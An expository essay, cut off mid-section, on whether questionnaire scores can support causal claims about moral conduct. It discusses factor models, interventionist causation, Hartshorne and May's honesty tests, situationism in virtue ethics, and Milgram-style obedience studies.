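# Whether survey-based psychological measures can establish the causes of moral behaviour

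## What a questionnaire score is and what a claim about causes requires

Psychologists who study moral character mostly measure it by self-report, which means asking people about themselves. A questionnaire on honesty, moral concern or empathy consists of items, which are statements or questions such as "I would never keep money that belonged to somebody else". Respondents rate how far they agree with each item, and the researcher adds up the ratings to get a score. The scores often correlate with what people do, so it is natural to describe honesty or empathy as the cause of the behaviour. People have long disputed whether the scores can support that causal claim. The dispute is partly about statistics and partly about what it means for one thing to cause another.

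Suppose a woman who once scored high on an honesty questionnaire finds a wallet full of cash and returns it to its owner. A friend says she returned it because she is honest. The friend may mean any of three things. The first is a claim about prediction, that people with scores like hers return wallets more often than people with low scores. The second is a claim about a common cause, that a single attribute, honesty, caused her answers to all the items. The third is a claim about change, that she would have kept the money if she had been less honest and everything else had been the same.

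One of these claims can be true while another is false. Mõttus (2016), in *Towards more rigorous personality trait-outcome research*, mentions that countries whose inhabitants rate themselves as more conscientious tend to be poorer and to have lower life expectancy. The ratings can predict wealth and longevity, but this does not show that conscientiousness makes the average person poor or shortens their life. Likewise, a common cause of the answers may not affect conduct. A wish to look good might produce all the woman's answers without affecting what she does with a wallet she finds on an empty street.

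Researchers know this, but they still move from claims about correlation to claims about causes. Mõttus collects examples from studies that link personality to health, income and divorce. In one large review, the researchers denied assuming that traits directly cause these outcomes, then wrote throughout that traits "lead to" and "affect" them. He does not blame them much. Nearly everyone who correlates a trait with an outcome hopes to explain the outcome, which requires identifying a cause.

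### The one-factor model

The usual statistical form of the common-cause claim is the one-factor model, which descends from Charles Spearman's work on intelligence tests in 1904. For each item i it has one equation:

xᵢ = λᵢθ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's answer to the item. The latent variable θ (theta) is an unobserved quantity assumed to explain the correlations among the items, which in the example would be honesty. The loading λᵢ (lambda) is how strongly the answer to this item depends on θ. The residual εᵢ (epsilon) is everything else that affects the answer to this item alone, such as a misread word or resentment of the tax office. Factor analysis fits such equations to data, and the latent variables it produces are called factors.

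The model requires the residuals to be unrelated to θ and to one another, so items i and j have only θ in common. If the answers and θ are each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the correlation between the two items is λᵢλⱼ, the product of their loadings. For example, if four items each have a loading of .7, every pair correlates at .7 × .7 = .49. Differences in θ also account for 49 percent of each item's variance, and the item's residual accounts for the other 51 percent.

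The model also implies local independence, which means that among people with exactly the same θ, answers to different items are uncorrelated. This follows because θ does not vary within such a group and the residuals are unrelated. We cannot observe θ, so we can only check this indirectly. With four items, the correlation between items 1 and 2 multiplied by the correlation between items 3 and 4 must equal the corresponding product for each of the other two pairings, because all three products equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. Real data can violate this requirement, so the model can fail the check, and we learn something about the correlations when it passes.

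### Reflective and formative models

A researcher who adopts a reflective model assumes that the attribute represented by θ causes the answers. The equation itself does not imply this. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) uses dominance as an example. Dominant people are more inclined than submissive people to agree that they would make good military leaders, and under the reflective model they agree because they are dominant.

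In a formative model, by contrast, the measured items determine the variable. The standard example is socioeconomic status, which researchers measure by combining income, education and neighbourhood into one index. When someone gets a raise, her status rises because her income did, and no earlier rise in status caused the raise. The index may be useful, for instance in predicting health, and may even act as a single variable in doing so, but this does not show that status exists apart from its components.

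Psychologists nearly always choose the reflective model, and Borsboom and colleagues argue that this choice commits them to realism, the view that the latent variable exists whether or not anyone measures it. If a latent variable were merely a weighted sum of answers, Borsboom and colleagues reason, each set of items would define its own variable. The variable behind items a and b would differ from the variable behind items b and c, and psychologists could not even hypothesise that a, b and c all measure the same thing. But they do this constantly, as when they treat two honesty questionnaires as measures of one attribute.

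Their other main argument is that testers can only be mistaken about who is more honest if there is a fact about who is more honest. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on a test of honesty. Under the theory behind the test, Jane may still be more honest, and the theory can even be used to calculate the probability of such a mistake. Someone who regards honesty as a useful fiction would have to give up the idea that a score estimates anything.

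A year later, the same three authors, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, built this realism into a definition of validity in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). Validity is whether a test measures what its users take it to measure. On their definition, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. This is much more demanding than predictive validity, which is only how well the scores predict something else. An honesty questionnaire could predict very well who returns lost wallets and still be invalid in their sense, if no attribute of honesty was producing the answers.

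The realist argument establishes only what a psychologist commits herself to when she fits a reflective model and talks of estimating somebody's honesty. It does not establish that the commitment is true, and Borsboom and colleagues do not claim that it does.

### Different causes, the same correlations

Even if the one-factor model fits the answers, we can't conclude that one attribute produced them. A small example shows why.

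The four items with loadings of .7 correlate at .49 in every pair. Four other items might have no common attribute behind them. Suppose each answer is the sum of 100 small influences, independent and equally strong, which might be habits, memories, fears, family rules or anything else. Every set of three items shares 24 influences that don't reach the fourth, every pair shares 1 more that reaches no other item, and each item has 25 of its own.

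Each item has 100 influences, of which 72 (3 × 24) come from the three different sets of three it belongs to, 3 come from its three pairs, and 25 are its own. Any two items appear together in two of the sets of three, so they share 48 influences (2 × 24) plus the one that belongs to them as a pair, for a total of 49. Because the 100 influences on each item are equal and independent, sharing 49 of them means a correlation of .49.

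So the correlations exactly match those of the one-factor model, even though no single influence affects all four items. If the influences and the terms of the one-factor model are all normally distributed, the two models produce the same overall pattern of answers, and a larger sample would not help to tell them apart. Cronbach's alpha, the most common index of a questionnaire's reliability (the share of variation in a score that is not measurement error), is .79 in both cases.

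The score can predict conduct in the second case too. Let a person's record of returning lost property depend entirely on the 24 influences that items 1, 2 and 3 share. The total score on the four items then correlates with that record at about .47, which most researchers would be delighted with. Item 4 contributes nothing to this, and nothing that deserves the name of honesty runs through all the answers. (Comparing the items one by one can expose a case like this, though researchers seldom do it.)

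Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that more than one account of how the data arose fits the data equally well. Borsboom and colleagues give other examples. If people toss a set of coins and a researcher records heads and tails as right and wrong answers, the results perfectly fit the Rasch model, a relative of the factor model for items with two possible answers. A model with five continuous factors also implies the same means, variances and covariances as a model with six distinct types of people, so researchers cannot tell from these statistics whether people differ in degree along five dimensions of personality or belong to six types.

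Items can also affect one another. A man who stops padding his expenses may come to dislike lying to his wife, and the dislike may make him more careful with his next expense claim. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, point out that a one-factor model may fit such mutually dependent items well, depending on how strong the effects are. The model would then be fine as a description, but if it were read causally, as a reflective model, it would wrongly predict that changing one of the habits leaves the others as they were.

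### Observing a variable and setting it

The rival accounts differ in what they imply about changes from outside. Such changes are central to the interventionist account of causation, on which, roughly, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains this with a barometer. A drop in air pressure moves the needle and also brings a storm. A falling needle is therefore a reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y when we observe that X has the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for its probability when someone sets X to that value. A study that correlates honesty scores with returned wallets estimates the first quantity, but the friend's claim about change requires the second.

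The philosopher James Woodward defines "in the right way" by four conditions, which are easiest to follow with an imaginary experiment. A researcher runs a course meant to make people more honest, and later drops wallets in their path.

- The course must fix how honest the participants are, in place of whatever fixed it before.
- It must not affect the returning of wallets by a route that bypasses honesty. If participants leave the course suspecting that any wallet on the pavement is a test, they may return it without being any more honest.
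- Nothing that affects the returning of wallets by some other route may also decide who takes the course. This fails if well-off people sign up more readily and also have less use for the cash.
- The course must leave the other causes of returning wallets as they were, such as the risk of getting caught.

No real course would meet all of these conditions. They describe an ideal experiment, which real experiments approximate more or less closely.

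Some statisticians hold that a cause must be something people can manipulate. The essay *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* defends Pearl's framework against this view. In that framework, manipulation is a convenient way to find out about causal relations that exist regardless. The Stanford entry leans toward a middle position, in which the intervention need not be physically possible but someone must be able to describe it coherently and work out what would follow from it. This standard is more useful for honesty. Nobody can adjust a person's honesty directly, which alone would be a poor reason to deny that honesty has effects. But anyone who claims that honesty made the difference should be able to say what is different about the woman in the imagined case.

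Psychologists who write about method have largely adopted the same idea. Rohrer and colleagues (2022) write that a causal effect implies that a real or hypothetical intervention on one variable would change another "for at least some people". Honesty could affect whether people return wallets in this sense even if it had no effect on whether the woman returned this one.

Without an experiment, a correlation between a questionnaire score and moral conduct has three familiar explanations besides the measured trait causing the conduct. The first is confounding, where something else produces both. A secure income, for example, may make it easier both to describe oneself as honest and to return a stranger's money. The second is reverse causation, since people who have behaved well may describe themselves accordingly afterwards. The third arises when respondents also report their own conduct, so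 that the two measures share a method. Respondents who like to present themselves favourably will claim both honest attitudes and honest deeds, and the two will correlate whatever they have actually done. Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference on human behaviour*, trace the general difficulty to the countless contributors to behaviour, some in people's surroundings and some in their internal states. Statistical adjustment can account only for the contributors that researchers have measured.

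### From differences among people to one person

The friend was talking about one woman, but a typical questionnaire study compares many people at one point in time. Borsboom and colleagues think that such a comparison does not justify causal claims about any one of those people.

Suppose the model implies a probability of .7 that someone at the woman's level of honesty will agree with a certain item. This might mean that she would agree 70 percent of the time if she could answer repeatedly with no memory of her earlier answers. It might equally mean that 70 percent of the people at her level always agree and 30 percent never do. Data from one sitting cannot show whether the probability describes her or only the proportion of people at her level who agree.

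Borsboom and colleagues accept that, across a population, differences in the attribute cause differences in the expected answers. They reject the claim that the attribute acts as a cause within an individual. In the standard model, a person's position on the latent variable is a constant, and they hold that a constant cannot be a cause because causes have to vary together with their effects. They interpret the claim that Einstein would have done worse on an intelligence test had he been less intelligent as a comparison between people, meaning that someone less intelligent, such as John, would have scored lower in Einstein's place.

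With height, we know that a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people. Platform shoes would have let Einstein reach a higher shelf, and a taller man in his place could have reached it too. Nobody has shown this equivalence for intelligence or honesty, and there is some evidence against assuming it. The methodologist Peter Molenaar and his co-workers simulated people who each had their own factor structure, some with one factor, some with two, and so on. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences among these people excellently, even when most of them had some other structure.

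The claim that a constant cannot be a cause seems to me, on the interventionist account, too quick.

Something that never changes can still be a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome. A house may always have had brick walls, and they may still be the reason it survived a fire, because wooden walls would have burned. In that example, we know the alternative is wooden walls. But a model of differences among people doesn't specify what it would mean for a particular person to be less honest, so we can't use it to determine what that person would then have done.

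In 2015, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued that a cause cannot operate only between people. On Pearl's theory, he argued, a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one part of that population, and he took this to mean at least one individual. If so, anyone who holds that variation in general intelligence causes variation in test scores must also hold that changing John's intelligence would change his scores. Borsboom sets out this objection and answers it in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015).

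Borsboom replies that a position on a latent variable is purely relative. If the variable follows a normal distribution, John's score of 1 means only that 84 percent of the population is below him. We could therefore lower his score from 1 to 0 either by making him less intelligent or by making everybody else more intelligent until the population average reaches his level. Both count as interventions on his position, but only the first changes John. Borsboom compares this to the cyclist Vincenzo Nibali, who wore the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first. If somebody else had ridden fast enough to beat him, Nibali would have finished second and not worn it, even if his own riding had been the same.

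This reply seems logically right, but Borsboom notes that it works only if the test scores are relative as well, and returning a wallet is not relative. If everyone else in the city became more honest overnight, the woman's rank would fall, but she would still hand back the wallet. The friend was certainly not talking about her rank. Borsboom himself finds the purely between-person reading unsatisfying and doubts that it can support psychologists' research on the neural basis of personality or the effect of a drug on depression.

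Whether Weinberger or Borsboom is right, explaining what she did with the wallet would require studying people as they change. If Weinberger is right, the causal claim includes a claim about what would happen inside individuals, which comparing different people at one time does not test. Borsboom's position allows a causal claim that does not extend to individuals, but such a claim does not explain what she did. Borsboom and colleagues recommended measuring the same person repeatedly and checking whether her variation over time has the same structure as the variation among people. However, if her honesty never varies, repeated measurement will not reveal its effects.

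### The Big Five as composites

The same questions arise for the most widely used set of personality traits, the Big Five: Neuroticism, Extraversion, Openness, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness. A recent preprint, *The Big Five Personality Traits Are Composites Rather Than Common Causes*, argues that psychologists have been using the wrong kind of model for them. A reflective model requires that a single attribute cause the responses to each trait's items, but the five traits do not correspond to five biological, environmental or mental entities. It also requires local independence, which is implausible when the items affect one another directly and overlap in meaning. The preprint proposes treating each trait as a composite, a sum of its items, without assuming anything about what caused the responses.

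Treating the Big Five as composites rather than factors would change, for instance, how reliability should be estimated. Cronbach's alpha is based on the correlations among different items, which makes sense if the items are all meant to measure the same thing. In a composite, each item contributes something of its own, so reliability depends on whether people give the same answer to the same item when they retake the questionnaire. Composites would work at least as well as factors for description and prediction. But according to the preprint, the Big Five are hardly useful for investigating causal effects under either model.

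Van Bork and colleagues make the best case for keeping the causal reading. They ask what would justify using factor analysis if, as descriptivists hold, a factor is a convenient summary of shared variance. A summary does not explain why the items correlate, or why researchers should keep the variance the items share and discard the rest. In their example of healthy eating, one person eats vegetables because she has a big garden, and another avoids sugar because he had strict parents. These causes are unrelated, but the differences they produce are fully part of how healthily people eat. Discarding what is specific to each item makes sense only if the aim is to identify a common cause, and so does requiring local independence. Van Bork and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers propose the common cause as a hypothesis and then try to refute it, by intervening on the items where possible.

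This is sound advice about how to use factor analysis, but it doesn't support the hypothesis itself. Van Bork and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting a model causally does not make the mechanism causal. They also remark that if the nature of extraversion is unknown, there is little support for the usual practice of interpreting only the variance its items share. A defender of the composite view could accept all of these points.

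Those who believe that the traits are real causes can defend that view in other ways. McCrae and Sutin (2018), in *A Five-Factor Theory Perspective on Causal Analysis*, work from a theory in which biological structures give rise to trait levels, traits and the environment together produce acquired characteristics, and a person's characteristics interact with situations to determine what she does. Traits then affect particular acts indirectly, so weak or irregular effects on conduct would not be very surprising. This protects the theory but also makes it harder to test. In 2012, Borsboom and several co-authors treated the poor fit of a factor model as a sign that latent variables do not explain the Big Five. A blog post directed at them, *The Misguided Attack of a Meta-Psychometrician* (2019), reasonably objects that misfit does not show that the traits do not exist. The model may be wrong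 in some other respect, for example because two items have similar wording. For much the same reason, good fit does not prove a common cause either.

Honesty could still be a cause if it were a composite, as van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016) argue in *Composites Can Be Causal Too*. The number of people on a train is the number of men plus the number of women, and it determines how long it takes to find a seat. Once you know the total, knowing the number of women doesn't help you predict the wait any better. But the total is not enough to predict the number of high heels on the train, which also depends on how many passengers are women. A composite can therefore act as a cause when its parts are interchangeable with respect to the outcome, which has to be checked separately for each outcome.

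When the components of a composite score have different effects, it is unclear what changing the score would do. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, which combines a kind that protects against heart disease (HDL) with a kind that promotes it (LDL). Two people with the same total can have very different prospects, and the effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. Mõttus and colleagues (2020) suspect that the problem is worse for many broad constructs in personality research, because variation in them may have no individual causes that people could identify, let alone intervene on. Honesty may or may not resemble cholesterol in this respect. If a programme raised people's honesty scores by making them more scrupulous about expenses and tax returns, it might also make them much more likely to return lost wallets, or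 it might not affect that at all, and the total score would be the same in both cases.

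## Tests of schoolchildren's honesty and the consistency of moral conduct

Someone who is honest on her tax return might not return a lost wallet. To find out whether people who are honest in one situation are also honest in others, a researcher has to watch the same people in several situations where they could gain by being dishonest. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May did this with American schoolchildren in the 1920s, and psychologists and philosophers still disagree about what the results mean.

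### The Character Education Inquiry

Hartshorne and May ran the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University, with the Institute of Social and Religious Research. They published their results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930. The first, *Studies in Deceit* (1928), covers cheating, lying and stealing. Nearly 11,000 pupils took part, most of them aged eight to sixteen, though not every pupil took every test.

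The pupils did not know that the researchers were testing their honesty. In one kind of cheating test, they did an ordinary school exercise, such as a vocabulary test, and handed it in. The researchers secretly copied the answers, then returned the papers with an answer key and asked the pupils to mark their own work. Changes to the original answers were evidence of cheating. In another kind, pupils had to put pencil marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so hard that a high score almost certainly meant they had peeped. Modern cheating games for adults, which use dice and coins, rely on similar reasoning about chance. Other tests used homework, party games and athletic contests in which the children recorded their own results.

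In a stealing test, each pupil received a box of puzzles with a coin in it. The boxes looked identical, but the researchers could tell which pupil had returned a box without the coin. To test lying, the researchers later asked pupils whether they had cheated or had help. They also used a questionnaire about everyday virtues, such as always obeying one's parents cheerfully, and counted pupils who claimed too many of these virtues as lying.

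The team also measured what pupils knew about right and wrong. In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, Hartshorne and May (1927) describe these tests and discuss how children's standards relate to their behaviour. They did not assume that the two were closely related.

The honesty tests correlated with one another at only about .23 on average. A pupil who copied answers in class was somewhat more likely to take the coin, but many pupils did one and not the other. The correlations were much higher when the situation stayed the same. Copying from an answer key correlated at nearly .8 with copying from the key to a parallel test six months later. Few children were consistently honest or dishonest, and Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation".

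The psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed Hartshorne and May's data in *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963). Some of the tests were unreliable, which limited how strongly they could correlate with others. Burton kept the six tests with reliabilities above .70 and calculated their first principal component, the weighted sum that captures as much of their variance as possible. It accounted for 35 to 43 percent of the variance, depending on how he treated the reliabilities. He concluded that children have some general tendency to be honest when tempted, although he agreed with Hartshorne and May that they do not divide into the honest and the dishonest. He also found that more similar tests correlated more strongly.

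Burton's percentages seem to support a general trait more strongly than a correlation of .23 does, but the difference is small. Even if the six tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for a sixth of the variance, or 17 percent. If every pair of tests correlated equally, a first component accounting for 35 percent would require correlations of .22, and 43 percent would require correlations of about .32. Burton and the original investigators therefore agreed fairly closely about how consistent the children were, but disagreed about whether that was consistent enough to be called a trait. A principal component is only a weighted sum, so it does not show that one attribute caused the conduct.

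### From inconsistent pupils to doubts about character

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel used such findings to argue generally against broad personality traits. Across many traits, he found that correlations between questionnaire scores and conduct, or between conduct in different situations, rarely exceeded about .30. Psychologists who attributed broad traits to people were assuming much more consistency than anyone had demonstrated, and Mischel called the idea of such traits "untenable". He did not deny that people differ, or that their histories and genes affect what they do.

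Philosophers mostly ignored this research until the 1990s, when it became a problem for virtue ethics, the family of moral theories in which character traits such as honesty and courage are central. Gilbert Harman's *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999) argued that there was no good evidence for character traits as people ordinarily think of them. Harman held that we attribute conduct to character because of the fundamental attribution error, a tendency to overlook the situation and credit or blame the person. The friend who said the woman returned the wallet because she was honest may have made this error.

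The argument depends on what counts as a character trait. *Moral Character and Social Science Research* sets out a version shared by Harman and the philosopher John Doris, which starts from the premise that character traits are broad dispositions that help to explain conduct. The next step is to show that conduct varies with trivial features of the situation and hardly at all with these supposed dispositions. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. About 63 percent of those with time to spare offered help, against 10 percent of those who were late. Neither their religious outlook nor a recent reading of the parable of the Good Samaritan made a difference.

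Doris (2002) makes the case at book length in *Lack of Character*. His best-known example is an experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, in which some people found a dime in a phone booth and then met a woman who dropped her papers. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, 87 percent of those who found a dime helped her, against 4 percent of those who did not. The effect is surprisingly large for ten cents, but the experiment is weak evidence on its own, because it had only 41 participants and other psychologists who tried to repeat it two years later found no such effect.

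Doris defines his target in the chapter *Character and Consistency*. He calls it globalism, and it consists of three claims:

- Consistency: people reliably show a trait across many different situations, including situations that make the relevant behaviour difficult.
- Stability: people reliably show it when much the same situation recurs.
- Evaluative integration: someone with one good trait is more likely to have other good ones, and the same goes for bad traits.

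Doris accepts that traits can be stable over time in similar situations, but rejects the claims that they are consistent across different situations and that good traits tend to occur together. The schoolchildren's behaviour fits this view well. They tended to behave the same way when they faced the same temptation in March and in October, but often behaved differently when the temptations differed. For Doris, an honest person need not be honest every time, but the probability of honest behaviour must be markedly above chance. He also points out that we learn little from situations in which nearly everyone acts well, and more from those in which people differ. Researchers who test language models vary the situation partly for this reason.

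Doris proposes local traits in place of broad ones. A person might be reliably courageous when sailing in rough weather with friends but a coward in the same weather with strangers. A child might have a stable disposition to copy from answer keys and another to leave coins alone. On this view, a person's character is a loose collection of such narrow dispositions, some good and some bad.

These local traits describe the data better than a single trait of honesty, but they explain less. Doris himself acknowledges that trait explanations can become empty, as when we say that someone acted a certain way because he was disposed to. Narrowing the trait makes this worse. If we say that a pupil copied from the key in October because he is disposed to copy from keys, we learn that he also did it in March, but not whether he was afraid of failing, saw nothing wrong with copying, or thought everyone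 else was doing it. Which of these is true matters to a teacher who wants to change the pupil's behaviour.

Doris's critics also doubt that he has described what people mean by character. Kupperman, in *Indispensability of Character*, notes that people have long described someone as honest about money but less so about sex, or as brave in physical danger but timid about rejection. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks ordinary talk assumes perfectly general traits. But Doris's local traits are much narrower than honesty about money, and several of the Inquiry's tests correlated weakly with one another even though they all concerned cheating at school.

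Another reply, made in Metapsychology's review of *Lack of Character*, is that virtue may be rare. The review adds that even if finding a dime affects whether people pick up papers, it may not affect whether they intervene in a mugging. Both objections have some merit, but a defender who says that hardly anyone is virtuous can no longer use virtue to explain why ordinary people return wallets, which was the explanation at issue.

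### Averages and single acts

The psychologist Seymour Epstein accepted that the correlations were low but disputed the conclusion drawn from them. In papers from 1979 and 1980, he argued that a single act, like a single test item, depends partly on the person and partly on the circumstances of the occasion, such as a headache, a hint from a neighbour or an easy question. Nobody would measure intelligence with one item, so we should not expect one act to measure honesty or to predict another act well. When Epstein had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks, one day's records were typically a poor guide to another's, but averages over many days were often very stable.

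The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of this effect. Suppose each of k honesty tests has a variance of 1 and each pair correlates at r. Their total has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, because every test contributes its own variance and every pair adds its covariance twice. Two totals from two different sets of k tests have a covariance of k²r. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the correlation between the two totals, which is also the reliability of each:

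reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If ten tests correlate with one another at .20, the reliability of their total is 2 / 2.8, or .71. Tests that look nearly useless individually can therefore produce a fairly dependable total.

The result is quite different if we use the total to predict one further act. The covariance between the total and the new act is kr, which is 2. The standard deviation is the square root of 28, about 5.3, for the total and 1 for the single act, so the correlation is 2 / 5.3, or about .38.

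| Number of tests in the total | Correlation with another total of the same length | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 10 | .71 | .38 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |

As the number of tests grows, the middle column approaches 1, but the last column never exceeds .45, the square root of .20. Even if we knew a child's long-run average perfectly, it would account for only 20 percent of the variance in what she did next.

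If scores are roughly normally distributed, a child in the more honest half of her class on the ten-test total has about a 75 percent chance of being in the more honest half on a second ten-test total. Her chance of being in that half on a single new test is about 62 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance alone. The total is therefore useful to a school that wants to predict which pupils will cheat most over a year, but it gives a teacher little help in judging whether a particular pupil changed her answers on a particular day.

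Mischel was right that a broad trait usually predicts a particular act poorly, and Epstein was right that this is compatible with large and lasting differences in how people act on average. Averaging can mislead, though, if all the acts come from similar situations. Mischel and Philip Peake replied to Epstein in 1982 with observations of college students' conscientiousness, such as their punctuality and the neatness of their notes. Averaging each behaviour over repeated occasions made it much more stable over time, but the averages for different behaviours still correlated with one another at only about .13. Similarly, averaging a pupil's copying over ten vocabulary tests gives a good measure of how she behaves in vocabulary tests, but measuring her honesty requires tests that cover the range of situations in which honesty is supposed to show itself.

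Even a well-chosen average does not show what causes the conduct it measures, because several influences together can make it as reliable as a single attribute would. Hartshorne and May found plausible influences of this kind: more intelligent pupils and pupils from better-off homes cheated less, and classmates cheated to similar degrees. A boy who finds schoolwork hard has more to gain from seeing an answer key, so he may cheat on ten school tests in a row without caring any less about honesty than a girl who already knows the answers. His ten-test total would be highly reliable and would predict his cheating on the next ten tests well, for a reason that has little to do with honesty.

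### Traits as distributions and virtues as reasons

In studies published in 2001, William Fleeson had students report several times a day, for about two weeks, how they had been acting in the last hour or so. A typical student was talkative at some times and quiet at others, and varied about as much over the two weeks as students differed from one another. But each student's average was very stable from one week to the next. Fleeson concluded that a trait is best described as a distribution of states, meaning how often a person acts in a more or less extraverted, or honest, way. Two people's average honesty can differ reliably even though their distributions overlap so much that the less honest person acts more honestly than the other on many occasions.

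A distribution of each student's acts describes the schoolchildren better than either a fixed inner quantity or the situation alone. However, the distribution is made up of the acts it is supposed to explain. A student does not lie on Tuesday because lies make up 10 percent of her conduct. Fleeson saw this, and later worked with Eranda Jayawickreme on whole trait theory, which treats the distribution as the descriptive half of a trait and adds an explanatory half, made up of the goals, beliefs, interpretations and habits that turn a situation into a response. A causal claim would have to be tested on the explanatory half, for instance by changing a goal and seeing whether the distribution shifts. Fleeson's original data were also self-reports, though of recent behaviour rather than general character, and people may misreport lies more readily than talkativeness.

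Virtue ethicists have another reason to think that a record of behaviour is not enough. Aristotle held that a virtuous person acts knowingly, from a settled character, and chooses the act for its own sake. The philosopher John McDowell holds that virtue involves a reliable sensitivity to what matters morally in a situation. An honest pupil would leave her answers alone because changing them would be cheating. Another may leave hers alone because she fears getting caught, and a third because she has nothing to correct. The Inquiry's tests give all three the same score. They may also score a child as dishonest if he misunderstood the instructions and thought he was meant to correct his paper.

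If virtue requires acting for the right reasons, those tests could neither establish that a child had the virtue of honesty nor rule out that a few children had it. But behaviour still matters. Doris argues in *Character and Consistency* that an account of a virtuous person's perceptions and motives is supposed to explain why she acts well, so it should still lead us to expect that she does. McDowell himself expects virtue to produce only right conduct, a very demanding standard that most of the schoolchildren did not meet. A virtue ethicist who holds that standard can still fairly ask for evidence about reasons as well as acts, such as whether a child who left the coin in the box would still leave it if detection were impossible.

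### Obedience and the agreeable participant

The pupils faced small temptations, and researchers could repeat and average the tests. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, by contrast, tested each adult once, in a situation that few would ever meet again. An experimenter told each participant to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. In the first published study, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did.

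In interventionist terms, Milgram changed the situation from outside and conduct changed with it, but he did not change anyone's personality. His results are therefore much better evidence that the situation caused obedience than that personality did not cause it. In any one version of the experiment some people stopped and others went on, so something about them or their recent experience must have differed. Milgram was certain that personality played a part but admitted that he had not found out how. Researchers also use different statistics for situations and persons, which can make the contrast between the two seem greater than it is. Converted into correlations, the effects of Milgram's changes to the situation are between .30 and .40, about the size that Mischel had considered disappointing for traits.

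Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé (2012), in *The prescriptive power of the television host*, moved the procedure to a television studio in France. Participants believed they were helping to make a game show pilot. A host, in front of an audience, told them to give another contestant shocks of up to 460 volts for each wrong answer. The contestant, an accomplice hidden in a chamber, cried out and begged them to stop. In the standard version, 81 percent of participants obeyed to the end. When the host left the stage early, 28 percent did, though that was only two people out of seven.

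About eight months later, an interviewer telephoned participants from the versions in which the host had stayed and asked them to take part in a seemingly unrelated opinion poll. Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, report the results for the 35 men and 31 women who answered. The poll included a short Big Five questionnaire, in which people rate how well 40 adjectives describe them. People who rated themselves as more agreeable and conscientious tended to have given stronger shocks. The highest shock a participant gave correlated .26 with Agreeableness and .34 with Conscientiousness, and was unrelated to the other three traits.

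Bègue and colleagues had predicted this pattern, which makes it less likely to be a chance result of testing five traits. The estimates are very imprecise, though, because the sample was only 66 people. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from .03 to .47 for Agreeableness and from .11 to .54 for Conscientiousness. In an earlier study with a different procedure, participants could obey an unethical request, refuse it or report it, and no standard personality measure distinguished those who obeyed from those who did not.

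The personality scores were also collected after the shocks, which makes a causal reading harder to support. People who had obeyed the host to the end might afterwards have preferred to see themselves as cooperative and dutiful rather than cruel or weak. Bègue and colleagues accept that taking part could have affected the participants' dispositions, but consider a strong effect unlikely because Big Five scores are fairly stable and eight months had passed. Their argument is reasonable, but a questionnaire given before the experiment would have been better evidence.

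If the association is real, it is less paradoxical than it looks, because agreeableness covers cooperation as well as warmth and sympathy, and one standard version of the Big Five explicitly includes compliance. Agreeable people dislike upsetting others and breaking norms. This usually makes them pleasant to be around, because the person they are trying not to upset is also the person their conduct affects. In the studio those were two different people. The host asked participants to go on, while the contestant, behind a door, asked them to stop. Going along with the host was cooperative in one sense, and one of the prompts told participants that they could not make the contestant lose.

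Conscientiousness raises a similar difficulty because it includes a sense of duty and a willingness to follow rules and finish tasks, even when the tasks aren't worth finishing. The participant who worked carefully through all 27 questions was doing what had probably earned her good marks and a good reputation. Hannah Arendt similarly described the conduct of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official whose trial prompted Milgram's research, as thoroughly normal and even desirable toward his family and friends.

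The agreeableness score in this experiment, like total cholesterol, combines components that may have opposite effects. A participant's sympathy with the contestant may have made her more likely to stop, while her wish to please the host made her more likely to continue, and both would raise her score. Bègue and colleagues report only the total scores, so we cannot tell whether the more cooperative participants gave stronger shocks despite their sympathy, or whether the sympathetic ones were among those who stopped.

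## Questionnaires with no meaningful content and correlations predicted from wording

Before psychologists use a questionnaire like the one in the game-show study, they usually check that people answer its items consistently, that a factor model fits the answers, and that the scores correlate with other measures. In *Rethinking Traditional Methods of Survey Validation* (2017), Andrew Maul, a specialist in psychological measurement, tested a questionnaire with no meaningful content and found that it passed these checks.

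### Maul's nonsense items

In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, Arias et al. (2020) describe and partly repeat three studies by Maul. In the first, 400 people answered a version of the psychologist Carol Dweck's growth mindset scale, whose eight items are about whether people can change how intelligent they are. Maul replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a word the philosopher W. V. Quine invented for a thought experiment about translation. One item became "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". The instructions asked for gut reactions and told participants not to look up unfamiliar words. In the second study, the items were strings of scrambled Latin that designers use as filler text. In the third, the items had no text, only numbers such as "1."

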